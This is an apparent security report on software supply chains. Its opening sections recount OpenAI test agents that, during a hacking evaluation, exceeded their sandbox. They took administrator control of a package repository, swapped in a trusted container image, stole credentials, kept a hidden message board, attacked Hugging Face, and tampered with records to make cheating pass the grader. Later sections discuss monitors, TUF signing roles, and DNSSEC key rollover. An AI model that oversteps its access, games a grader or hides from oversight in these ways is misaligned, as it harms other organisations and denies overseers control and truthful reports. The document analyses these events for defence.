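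| From July 9 | Could replace a stored item without being administrators | One trusted container image |
| July 13 and July 19 | Administrators again | None |

A container image is a packaged system from which a machine starts a new isolated environment. Beginning on July 9, agents placed their own image in the repository under the name of a trusted one. An agent was trying to get the machine it had been told to attack to use this image, which would have given the agent control of the machine and let it complete its task. Any other machine that requested the trusted image could have received the agents' image instead.

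OpenAI confirmed that the replacement had worked. It found no evidence that another run had downloaded or executed the image, but it does not explain how it checked or say whether it compared the other packages in the repository with their originals. Download records kept on the repository's own server would be weak evidence, because agents had been able to run commands there. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its key findings, but OpenAI does not say whether these included the finding about other runs.

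The altered image could have stayed in place for ten days, because OpenAI did not start shutting down the tests until July 19. Some features of the set-up limited the danger. Sandboxes last for only one run, so altered software would normally disappear with its sandbox, although the next sandbox could install it again. The repository served OpenAI's research environment, and the company reports no effect on its products or customers' data.

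On July 19 the agents also stole credentials for another part of the update pipeline, the system that builds and tests software for the research environment. OpenAI does not report any altered builds or say whether it checked for them.

At Hugging Face, agents used a stolen key to change a private source code repository, propose the change for merging and start the automated workflow that runs on new code. The proposal was closed without being merged or released. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had announced on July 16 that the company's container images and published packages were "verified clean", also without describing the method. The agents had write access to at least some of the source code, and Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a finding that no unauthorised package shipped does not rule out such access.

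### Three warnings before the attack

OpenAI had noticed parts of this activity well before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access.

On June 27, the day after agents became administrators of Artifactory, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a hacking test, and recognised that agents were using the repository both as a message board and as a way into the network. The staff on call still advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but they may have dismissed the signs of hacking because hacking was expected in the test.

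The third warning was the July outage, which revealed the takeover itself. OpenAI treated it as a security problem in one service, fixed the flaw, reported it to JFrog and restarted the tests within two days. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response, who decided whether to resume the tests, did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. The team in May and the responders in June had both seen the board.

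Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. But OpenAI dates the advice not to stop the test to June 27, so this account merges two events. OpenAI's own judgement of the early signals also varies slightly. Its technical report says some of them "could have triggered" an earlier response, while the shorter summary published the same day says they "should have".

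### Who noticed the attack first

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its monitoring system uses language models to sort security alerts, and several alerts together exposed the intrusion. Dubach, citing Hugging Face's timeline, reports that the agents entered its production systems on July 11 and that the company cut off their access on July 13.

It took OpenAI another week to realise that its agents were responsible. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of Artifactory's credentials. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and on July 20 warned Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, which helped the companies recognise that they were investigating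 the same incident.

The successful alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, but responders only began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, broke out of the repository's container to the machine running it, and created another administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that agents interfered with the tool, but an intruder with such credentials might be able to hide from it.

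OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which other AI models read the agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company had such monitors in July but did not run them on these tests. It made the estimate by applying its current monitoring to an attack it already understood, so the estimate is better evidence of whether the monitoring would catch the same behaviour again than of how it would handle something new.

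### Taking the repository back

In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. The responders reinstalled the machines known to be compromised and began rebuilding the whole group of machines, along with its database and storage. They blocked sandboxes from reaching Artifactory and later removed it from the research environment.

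This response was much broader than the one on July 5 and 6, when OpenAI repaired the repository and kept using it, and it also covered the research model. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the model's family by July 23, then found another version still in use on July 29. It encrypted the stored copies and restricted access to them.

OpenAI was never close to losing control permanently. The agents could add administrators to the repository, but they did not lock out the staff, who could still stop the tests, delete accounts and rebuild the machines. The agents mostly aimed their deception at the automatic grader. They tried to tamper with records of their work to make cheating look like a legitimate solution, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Agents that wanted to keep their access could have acted much more quietly during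 their nine days as administrators in June and July. These agents were discovered on July 5 only because they overloaded the service.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens.

Other companies that run Artifactory had the same flaws until they installed JFrog's fixes. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, reports that JFrog credited OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities in the release notes for one version.

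### The separations OpenAI has added

OpenAI's changes are meant to ensure that one compromised service no longer opens a way to everything else. As described in August, some were in place and others still under way:

- High-risk agents must run inside virtual machines, which separate them more strongly from the computer underneath.
- Two independent sets of network controls restrict what these agents can reach, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding group of machines.
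- High-risk agents may not reach the internet directly or through another service. They can use only a store of saved web content, and only where a task needs it.
- Agents and compromised services should not be able to change the network rules that confine them.
- Shared services that agents can still reach are to be isolated, restricted or replaced.

The fourth rule is meant to keep agents from gaining control-plane authority, as they had over the repository on June 26.

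OpenAI's monitors now also page staff at any hour about the most serious behaviour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the responders on June 27 would probably have had to stop the test if the alert had counted as serious enough.

The published plan focuses on isolating and monitoring agents. It does not include checking stored packages against their originals, which would be the direct defence against a replaced container image. A machine that compared the image's fingerprint with a value obtained from outside the repository would have rejected the replaced image.

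### What the two companies and outsiders emphasised

OpenAI's first statement, on July 21, presented the incident as showing how capable its models had become. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal. By late August, the company was calling the incident a "warning shot" and had accepted that its training, safeguards and handling of early warnings had all contributed.

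When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and recommends that others have such a model ready. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

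Both system design and the models' behaviour contributed to the incident, though some outsiders thought OpenAI's explanation focused too much on the models. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) argues that OpenAI made a familiar design mistake by isolating its agents from one another while letting them all reach one shared component with network access. OpenAI concedes that blocking direct internet access was insufficient while agents could exploit shared services. But the design alone does not explain why agents rebuilt the message board within days of losing it. Behaviour also changed in OpenAI's later experiments, where giving models the instructions and software used in its products cut their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold, although OpenAI calls some of these results preliminary.

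Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. The employees' reasoning matters more for understanding the early warnings, because the agents' records cannot show why staff let the test continue on June 27.

OpenAI allowed an outside investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days on the company's premises for METR, with Greenblatt on contract from Redwood Research, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood Research reports that within four hours agents had a method for cheating on every ExploitGym task, and that they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. It describes the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of that effort.

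The investigation covered only part of the incident. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to July 13, while METR gives the scope as June 26 to July 13. Both periods exclude July 19, when agents took over machines inside OpenAI. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, considers that episode even more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face. The public account of it comes from OpenAI.

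## Designs that split signing authority and protect a recovery path

OpenAI's agents needed only one stolen key to forge an administrator's login to its package repository. Software updates often depend on a single key too. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) examined the updaters of Firefox, Google, the main Linux distributions and others, and found that every system that signed its files relied on one key's signature. In 2008 an intruder at Red Hat signed malicious versions of OpenSSH with the company's key. Red Hat believed special hardware had kept the key itself safe, but it had no secure way to make customers' machines stop trusting the signed packages.

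Samuel and colleagues proposed an alternative called The Update Framework (TUF), which grew out of the updater for the anonymity network Tor. It divides release authority among several roles with separate keys, so stealing one key does limited damage. TUF fetches and checks updates, and other software installs them.

### Four roles in The Update Framework

The TUF specification requires four roles. (The 2010 paper calls the snapshot role the "release" role.)

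| Role | What its key holders sign | Where the keys belong | What a thief with only this role's keys could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of trusted keys for every role, including root itself | Offline | Take over all the roles |
| Targets | The checksums and sizes of the update files | Offline | Nothing yet |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Offline | Nothing yet |
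| Timestamp | The checksum of the latest snapshot, signed again at short intervals | Online | Hide new updates for a limited time |

An offline key is kept on a device with no network connection, so nobody can steal it remotely, but a person has to fetch the device for every signature. That would be impractical for the timestamp file, which may need a new signature every day. TUF therefore lets a server sign that file with an online key, and gives this key the least power because it is the most exposed.

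A role can have several keys. The root file lists them and the minimum number that must sign, which TUF's *Roles and metadata* calls the signature threshold. When a machine looks for an update, its client works through the files in this order:

1. It fetches any newer root files and checks their signatures.
2. It fetches the timestamp file and checks its signature, expiry date and version number.
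3. It fetches the snapshot and compares it with the checksum in the timestamp file.
4. It fetches the targets list and checks that its version matches the snapshot.
5. It downloads the update and compares it with the checksum in the targets list.

The client also checks the signatures and expiry dates of the snapshot and targets files. A thief without the root keys therefore needs enough keys from each of the other three roles to deliver malicious software. Samuel and colleagues expected some projects to keep the snapshot key online for convenience, which would leave the targets keys as the only serious obstacle.

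The holders of the targets keys can delegate part of their authority. In a trial version for PyPI, which then had just over 8,000 libraries, Samuel and colleagues gave every library its own role, so a developer could sign new versions of that library but no other. The drawback was a snapshot file of about 1.5 megabytes that changed whenever anyone published anything. Compression reduced it to 460 kilobytes, about as much as PyPI's existing installer already downloaded on each run without such protection.

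### Recovering from a stolen timestamp key

Suppose a vendor's root file, version 4, names five root key holders and requires three of them to sign. The timestamp file expires after a day, the snapshot after a week, the targets list after three months and the root file after a year. An attacker breaks into the download server and steals the timestamp key.

A thief who has only the timestamp key cannot deliver a malicious update, because the snapshot and targets files need signatures from other keys. But the thief can carry out a freeze attack by signing a new timestamp file every day that points to the old snapshot, so that machines find no updates and keep running software with known flaws. This works for at most a week, until the snapshot expires and the clients stop and report a possible attack. If the thief also had the snapshot key, the freeze could last up to three months.

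To recover, three of the root holders sign version 5 of the root file, which replaces the stolen timestamp key with a new one. The vendor regains control of the server and publishes the file. Each client checks for a new root file before anything else, so it finds version 5, verifies the signatures and stops trusting the stolen key.

The client then deletes its saved timestamp and snapshot files, which resets the version numbers it checks new files against. Clients reject any file with a lower version number than the last one they saw, which stops attackers from sending them old software. A thief could exploit this rule by signing a timestamp file numbered two billion, after which clients would reject the vendor's genuine files as out of date.

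Nobody has to visit the machines, but the vendor does have to get its files to them. A thief who still controls the server can withhold version 5, and the machines will stop updating when the old files expire.

### Why a stolen root threshold shuts out the owner

A new root file needs enough signatures from both the old and the new key holders. If version 1 requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, then at least two version 1 keys and three version 2 keys must sign version 2. The signatures prove that the old holders agreed to the change and that the new holders have working keys, so a vendor can't accidentally hand authority to keys nobody can use. A machine that has been off for years can catch up by fetching every root file it missed and checking each against the one before.

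Now suppose the thief steals three of the five root keys. The thief writes a version 5 that lists only the thief's own keys, signs it with the three stolen keys and the new ones, and sends it out. Every client that receives it accepts it. The vendor's five holders still have their keys and can all sign a version 6, but those clients now require signatures from the thief's keys and reject it. For any machine that has not yet received the thief's file, both sides can produce a valid version 5, and whichever file arrives first determines whose keys that machine will trust.

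The rule that let the vendor replace a stolen timestamp key now locks the vendor out. According to the specification, people would have to replace the root keys another way and should assume that the attackers have already installed malware, so "safely recovering from it is nearly impossible." The thousand machines that accepted key B were in the same position, but their attacker had to steal only one key instead of three.

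A thief with enough targets, snapshot and timestamp keys may not need the root keys. Client machines save the current root file on disk, and operating system updates run with administrator rights, so one malicious update signed with the stolen keys could overwrite that file or replace the update client. TUF's separation of root from targets therefore gives full protection only where installed software cannot alter the root file, for example because the update is for a confined app or the hardware protects the file.

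### Five signers or five copies of one signer

Threshold signing relies on the signers not all making the same mistake. Suppose each of five signers has a 5% chance of approving a harmful release, and their errors are independent. There are ten ways to pick three signers out of five, so the chance that exactly three approve it is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. Adding the small chances that four or five approve it brings the failure rate of a three-of-five rule to about 0.12%.

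A higher threshold would stop more harmful releases but would also make good ones easier to block. The last column below shows the results if each signer also has a 5% chance of being unavailable, perhaps because of a lost key.

| Signatures required, out of five | Harmful release gets through | Good release cannot go out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
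| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The last column shows a separate danger for root keys. If three of five holders permanently lose their keys, the vendor is locked out even without an attacker.

If the five signers are copies of one AI model that always fail together, a three-of-five rule fails 5% of the time, 43 times as often as with independent signers. Clients can't detect the problem because the signatures are valid and come from five different keys. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 different harmful releases would have about an 11% chance of getting at least one past five independent signers, and a better than 99% chance with the five copies.

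Mixing people and AI systems as signers helps only if copies of the same model cannot reach the signing threshold alone. The rule fails about 0.7% of the time with two copies and three independent people, but 5% of the time with three copies and two people, because three copies can approve a release whatever the people decide. A vendor should therefore count all copies of a model as one signer.

In practice, copies of the same model would not always fail together. When Anthropic showed copies of Mythos 5 only the outside systems' responses, they recognised most of the responses as real, which the copy that carried out the attack had not done. Giving each copy different evidence might reduce their shared errors, but it would not remove a flaw they had all acquired in training.

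Even a small correlation between signers' failures makes the three-of-five rule fail much more often. Suppose each signer still fails 5% of the time, but one percentage point of that comes from a shared cause, such as a misleading test report that all five read. The rule then fails about 1.1% of the time, nine times as often as with full independence. Human signers can share causes of failure too. Five employees of one company answer to the same managers, and if they keep their keys on laptops that receive the same updates, one hostile update could steal all five keys.

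### Replacing the DNS root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of machines. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers. Resolvers, the servers and devices that look up names for users, can check these signatures against a single trust anchor, the root key. Like software publishers, the keepers of this key have to replace a trust anchor on machines around the world that they do not control.

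*Root KSK Ceremonies* describes how IANA, which maintains the root's records, uses the key. Usually four times a year, IANA staff hold a ceremony with "trusted community representatives" from outside. They use the root key to sign the working keys that will sign the root's data for the next three months. The root key, like TUF's, is therefore rarely used. But resolvers check only one signature from one key. The division of authority depends on the hardware and procedures at the ceremony, and a resolver cannot verify how many people took part.

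*Roll, Roll, Roll your Root*, by Müller, Thomas and colleagues, reports that ICANN, the organisation responsible for IANA, first replaced the key in October 2018, a year later than planned. The internet community had agreed in advance how much disruption would justify reversing the change. ICANN reported that the few problems were far below that level and that it had found no significant number of users with lasting trouble.

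The second replacement took longer to arrange because the pandemic restricted attendance at ceremonies and new hardware then required a new key. IANA generated that key in April 2024 and published it on January 11, 2025. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains that many resolvers automatically trust a new key after seeing it in the root's data, signed by the current key, for 30 days. By July 2026, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send it data had adopted the new key.

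The new key has signed the root's data since October 11, 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was evaluating reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major disruption in the first days, but it cited an administrator's report that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could not look up signed domains, which left emails undelivered.

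Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, found that his ASUS router was rejecting genuine answers as forgeries, so Reddit's main page loaded without its images. The router had the manufacturer's latest firmware, dated August 31, 2026, which still contained only the old key more than nineteen months after IANA had published the new one. IANA could not make a manufacturer install the new key. An independent version of the firmware had included it since February.

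The 30-day wait offers a protection that TUF lacks, since a TUF client accepts a properly signed root file at once. If someone stole the DNS root key and used it to introduce their own key, resolvers that follow the automatic procedure would not trust the new key for a month. An unexpected key in a public list is also much easier to notice than a backdoor in compiled code. But a legitimate emergency replacement would have to wait just as long.

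IANA plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027, delete it on April 29, and generate the next key the following day.

### Recovery paths the pipeline cannot write to

Keys can be replaced remotely only while machines still run an update client that works as designed. Once a hostile update has rewritten the client, the owner needs something the update could not change. Four common safeguards can provide this, though each can fail.

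The first design protects recovery below the operating system, in the firmware that starts the machine. In its 2018 guidelines, SP 800-193, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks manufacturers to protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that occur and restore a good version. Typically, a small program that ordinary updates cannot alter runs first and checks the main firmware. If the check fails, the program restores a clean version from storage that the operating system cannot write to.

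Someone with the manufacturer's signing key could defeat this by signing malicious firmware, which would then pass the check. The guidelines also provide for an authorised person to force a recovery, which would help as long as the recovery copy was still clean. If the same key can authorise changes to both the firmware and the recovery copy, someone who stole that key could replace both. Restoring the firmware does not repair the operating system, but it does let the owner start the machine reliably from a clean installation disk.

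Many phones and other devices keep two copies of the operating system in separate storage partitions. The machine runs from one while the update client writes the new version to the other, then restarts from the new version. If the new version repeatedly fails to start, the machine goes back to the old one. This works well against updates that crash the machine immediately, as CrowdStrike's did, provided the faulty file is in the partition the machine stops using.

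A hostile update can defeat the second partition by behaving normally until the machine has marked the new version as successful. It can then overwrite the old copy, or wait for the next routine update to do so. Many devices also store the lowest version number they will accept, so that an attacker cannot reinstall an old version with known flaws. A hostile update may be able to raise this number so that the device refuses the clean version. Debian had to work around a milder form of this problem by labelling its older, safe copy of XZ as an upgrade.

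An attacker on the network can't reach offline backups. Maersk's one surviving copy of its directory was offline by accident. Offline backups fail if they already contain the harmful change. A company that keeps 30 daily backups will have no clean one left if a change goes unnoticed for 31 days, and the Orion backdoor went unnoticed for far longer. It is safer to restore only data from backups and reinstall software from a separate source, although the data can include a stolen credential or an extra administrator account. Backups also fail if staff routinely leave the backup drive connected, or if the decryption key is on one of the lost machines.

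Emergency accounts let administrators log in when the normal sign-in system has failed or been taken over. The organisation typically keeps a long password or a physical security key for the account in a safe. An intruder who controls the directory can delete any emergency account in it, so at least one has to exist elsewhere, such as on the machines themselves or with the cloud provider. After the CrowdStrike outage, the cloud providers' separate controls let administrators repair servers that would not start. Intruders can also use an emergency account to get in, because it bypasses the usual checks, so any use of it should set off an alarm that the person logged in cannot turn off from that account.

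These four safeguards can share a weakness if one supplier's updates reach the firmware, the backup software and the device that reads the security key. An organisation can test whether a recovery path is independent by checking who can write to it, whose signatures it accepts and what staff need in order to use it. If these depend on the update pipeline, the recovery path will fail when the pipeline does. A clean disk kept in a locked cupboard passes this test, but staff have to take it to each machine by hand.

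### When the authorised signer makes the harmful release

None of these signature checks stops the legitimate key holders from signing something harmful. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge this. They assume that a project's internal processes are secure, and they treat anyone who can get arbitrary files signed as having stolen the key. SolarWinds could have adopted TUF in full and still delivered the Orion backdoor with valid signatures. Delegation would have limited Jia Tan, an authorised signer, to releasing XZ, but that would not have kept the backdoor out of the login server, which loaded XZ's library.

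Requiring more signatures can help if each signer first rebuilds the software independently and signs only if the result matches, but not if every signer approves whatever the same build server produces. Neither independent rebuilding nor a provenance attestation can expose malicious code that is already in the source.

The objection is weaker for recovery. If different people hold the release keys and the root keys, the root holders can withdraw a rogue signer's authority. Machines will then accept a clean version from someone else, unless the harmful release has already rewritten their update clients. Similarly, Debian's users could get the older version of XZ at once because their machines trusted Debian's key, not Jia Tan's.

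Splitting signing authority may let a vendor use AI systems in a release pipeline without giving them control of it. An AI system could safely hold the timestamp key, which software has to use unattended anyway. It could also have one vote among the targets signers, shared by all its running copies. People would hold all the root keys and control the recovery path. This would take little of their time, because root holders sign only when keys change or the root file is about to expire. The DNS root needs only about four signing ceremonies a year.

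The root holders can end this arrangement themselves. Under TUF's rules, three of five holders could sign a new root file that lowers the threshold to one and names an AI system's key as the only root key. They might do it to save time, much as scripts at Bashi set the number of required approvals to zero. Every client would accept the change, and after that only the AI system could sign a root file to reverse it.

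## Spread, detection and recovery compared across the cases

Splitting release authority among several people helps little if a harmful change replaces the keys they would use to reverse it before anyone notices. Detection took 14 minutes in one of the incidents described so far and almost nine months in another. The table compares the incidents and lists the agents on PyPI and those on RubyGems separately. Where an attack had both a visible release and a hidden part, the "Time unnoticed" column covers both.

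| Incident | Reached | Speed | Time unnoticed | Change in access control | Who noticed | What allowed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya (2017) | More than 2,000 Ukrainian companies; about 62,000 machines at Maersk | About ten companies a minute; Maersk in seven minutes | Backdoor: at least 74 days. Destruction: obvious at once | None known; the malware reused administrators' credentials | Victims, then ESET | A directory copy that was offline by accident; other companies' networks |
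| SolarWinds (2020) | Under 18,000 customers; fewer than 100 broken into | Releases over about three months; break-ins by hand | 263 days | Forged tokens and added credentials | FireEye, a victim | Agencies kept their administrator accounts and could go offline to rebuild |
| XZ Utils (2024) | Development versions of several Linux systems | 32 days | Backdoor: at most 32 days. Danger from Jia Tan's write access: about 15 months | An outsider became a maintainer | A developer puzzled by slow logins | Distributors' own keys; Collin's separate website and code server |
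| CrowdStrike (2024) | 8.5 million machines | 78 minutes | Bad file: at most 78 minutes. Underlying fault: up to 142 days | None | Anyone whose machine crashed | Safe mode, USB sticks, cloud providers' controls |
| Cline (2026) | About 4,000 downloads | Eight hours | 14 minutes | Installed an agent that stayed when users removed Cline | StepSecurity's monitoring | Maintainers still controlled the npm package |
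| TanStack (2026) | 84 versions of 42 packages; at least 170 packages in all | Under six minutes for the first 84 versions | Packages: 29 minutes. Intruder at Grafana Labs: almost five days | Stolen publishing tokens and other credentials | An outside researcher | npm could delete packages; Apple could block new apps signed with OpenAI's old certificate |
| Mythos 5 on PyPI (2026) | 15 systems | Under an hour | Package: under an hour. Anthropic's role: up to 16 weeks | A new PyPI account; one company's database credentials | PyPI's automatic checks, then Anthropic | PyPI was outside the agent's control |
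| OpenAI's agents on RubyGems (2026) | More than 2,000 packages | Two days | Packages: under a day. OpenAI's role: four months until outsiders named it | Thousands of new accounts; attempted key theft | Mend, then outside researchers | RubyGems controlled registration and could delete packages |
| OpenAI's package repository (2026) | The repository; 41 Hugging Face servers | From one server to several groups of servers in under 13 hours | Administrator access: nine days | Agents made themselves administrators | Staff, after an outage; Hugging Face | Staff could still stop the tests and rebuild the machines |

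Every recovery relied on something the failed pipeline could not alter, but nobody had intended Maersk's offline directory copy or Collin's separate website as a safeguard. No intruder in these cases tried hard to lock the owners out, so the last column is weak evidence of what would work against an intruder who did.

### Visible releases and hidden access

Releases that crashed machines or carried malware that scanners recognise were noticed within minutes or hours. Hidden changes took much longer to notice. The Orion backdoor went undetected for up to 263 days, and the danger from Jia Tan's write access went undetected for about fifteen months.

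How long a compromise lasted may depend on how many people were examining the software, as well as on how well the attackers hid. M.E.Doc and Orion were closed products, whereas security companies continuously scan new packages on npm and PyPI. The XZ backdoor was well hidden, but it was in public code and lasted at most 32 days. Nine selected cases are too few to separate the two effects.

Malicious packages that steal credentials can also go undiscovered for years. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on using language models to analyse malicious PyPI packages, cites a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. It had 37,100 downloads, fewer than 30 a day, so it probably attracted little attention.

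Many attacks also have a visible part and a hidden part, as with the TanStack packages and the later intrusion at Grafana Labs, so the short times in the table measure how long a bad release went unrecognised, not how long attackers could use what it had collected.

### How long malicious packages stay online

The best recent data come from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026. In each, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing npm or PyPI packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The longest known time was 2.5 days, but one release's removal time is unknown.

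*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that malicious packages published between 2015 and 2019 were available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them, with a median of 67 days and a maximum of 1,216. Scanning has probably improved since then, but the drop from 67 days to 3.1 hours is not a measure of that improvement because the studies differ. Santos-Grueiro studied only takeovers of packages that already had users, who might complain. The older collection was broader, and its figures cover the time until the public report rather than until removal.

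The takeover of agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building AI agents, fits the recent pattern. On November 17, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI that stole credentials every time Python started. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the danger period at about 45 minutes, from 20:35 to roughly 21:20 UTC. At the package's usual rate of 190,000 downloads a month, that would be only about 200 downloads. But the malware looked for build-system credentials, so even one successful theft could have given the attackers a way into another company's releases.

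Endor Labs, which sells such scanning, says in *agent-framework compromised* that it detected each version within three minutes. By 21:13 the first was gone from PyPI, but the second was already available as the latest version. Deleting a release does not stop the attacker from publishing another.

All of these figures are biased because they leave out attacks that nobody has found, and adding more known cases would not fix this. Santos-Grueiro included an attack only if a public advisory or post-mortem named the malicious versions. Suppose attackers make ten obvious changes and plant ten hidden backdoors on the same day. Defenders find all the obvious changes within a day but only two of the backdoors in the first year. A researcher would then know of twelve attacks, ten of which lasted less than a day, and would miss the eight backdoors that were still working.

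None of the people who found the hidden changes was looking for a hijacked pipeline, which suggests that there are others no one has found. Freund was looking into slow logins, FireEye was checking an unfamiliar phone, and OpenAI's staff were repairing a crashed server.

### How many machines a bad release reaches

The number of machines that install a bad release depends on how fast they update and how long the release stays available. Suppose N machines run a program, and each hour a share λ of those still on the old version install the new one. After t hours, the number of machines with the bad release is

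N(1 − e^(−λt))

where e is about 2.718. Growth slows over time because fewer and fewer machines are left to update.

The table uses an illustrative rate of 5% an hour, not a measured one. It also shows the effect of a three-day cooldown, which stops every machine from installing the release in the first 72 hours.

| Time from release to withdrawal | Machines exposed, no cooldown | Machines exposed, three-day cooldown |
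|---|---|---|
| 1.7 hours | 8% | None |
| 24 hours | 70% | None |
| 4 days | 99% | 70% |
| 263 days | Practically all | Practically all |

A malicious version of LiteLLM, an open-source program that gives other software access to many AI models, was available on PyPI for 1.7 hours in October 2026. For the Orion backdoor, in the last row, a three-day cooldown would have shortened each customer's exposure by only three days out of 263, or about 1%.

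The formula uses the time until someone withdraws the release, not until someone detects it. Endor Labs says it detected the first agent-framework release after three minutes. If PyPI had removed the release then, about 0.25% of machines would have been exposed at this rate. Over 45 minutes, the figure is 3.7%, about fifteen times as many.

Real machines update at different rates. Build servers may fetch a new version within minutes, while some laptops stay switched off for weeks. Updates can also spread far faster when a vendor pushes them out automatically. If 90% of machines updated in the first hour, a bad release withdrawn after 78 minutes, as CrowdStrike's was, would still reach about 95% of them. In that case, fast withdrawal helps little and the main protection is a staged rollout.

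### What cooldowns can and cannot do

*Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that William Woodruff, who co-wrote PyPI's standard for attestations, made the case for cooldowns in November 2025. Woodruff looked at ten supply chain attacks, a sample he called very small. In eight of them, people could install the malicious version for less than a week. He concluded that a seven-day cooldown would have prevented most of the attacks from reaching users, and that a 14-day cooldown would have prevented all but one.

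The blogger insanitybit (2025) quotes these figures in *on dependency cooldowns* but objects that nobody can predict how well cooldowns would work once everyone used them. The objection is sound, because the attacks in the sample took place when most users installed new versions immediately, and attackers could respond to cooldowns by keeping malicious code dormant for longer than a week.

Santos-Grueiro's larger set gives similar results. A one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, and a seven-day cooldown would have kept out 40. Since no release with a known removal time lasted beyond 2.5 days, a three-day cooldown would have kept out as many as a seven-day one. These results assume a strict cooldown. The package manager pnpm now has a one-day cooldown by default, but it will install a version less than a day old if no older one meets the user's requirements.

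Most of the tools for delaying updates now exist. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the package managers Bun, Deno, uv, pip and npm all added or improved settings for this, according to a list on Willison's blog. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Only 135, about 9%, had adopted its cooldown in the ten months to April 2026, and they usually set it to seven days. Another project mistyped the setting's name, so its four-day cooldown had no effect.

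Critics also object that cooldowns are unfair. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, argues that cooldowns work by "free-riding on the pain and suffering of others." People who wait are safe only because others install the bad version first and get hacked. If everyone waited, nobody would raise the alarm. Paterson would prefer registries to hold new uploads in a queue.

Commenters in the online discussion *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* disagreed. They replied that a cooldown gives maintainers time to warn that someone has stolen their credentials, and gives others time to inspect the release. Scanners can also detect a malicious release before it harms anyone. Endor Labs' three-minute detection supports this reply, as does the March 2026 takeover of axios, a widely used npm package. Heffner writes in *patch fast let it bake*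 that Socket flagged the axios release about six minutes after publication, although it stayed available for about three hours.

The reply is convincing for malware that scanners can recognise, but Paterson has a point about well-hidden changes. Freund discovered the XZ backdoor because he was running a development version of Debian. If everyone had waited a month to update, nobody would have noticed slow logins during that month. Staged rollout handles this better than a universal cooldown because some machines, such as volunteers', still get each new version early.

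Seth Larson, who has written incident reports for PyPI, asked Nesbitt to write his comparison. Larson wants cooldowns to slow autonomous attacks enough for people to intervene. They could realistically do that against a worm like the one in the TanStack case, but a cooldown would not have stopped an intruder as patient as Jia Tan.

### Security fixes that cannot wait

A cooldown also delays genuine security fixes, and a published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. In the same illustration, with 5% of the remaining machines updating each hour, 30% would still lack the fix after a day without a cooldown, and all of them would under a three-day cooldown. If attackers worked out the flaw in a day, the cooldown would therefore more than triple the number of machines open to attack. If they took a week, the delay would hardly matter, because more than 99% of machines would have the fix by then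 even with the cooldown.

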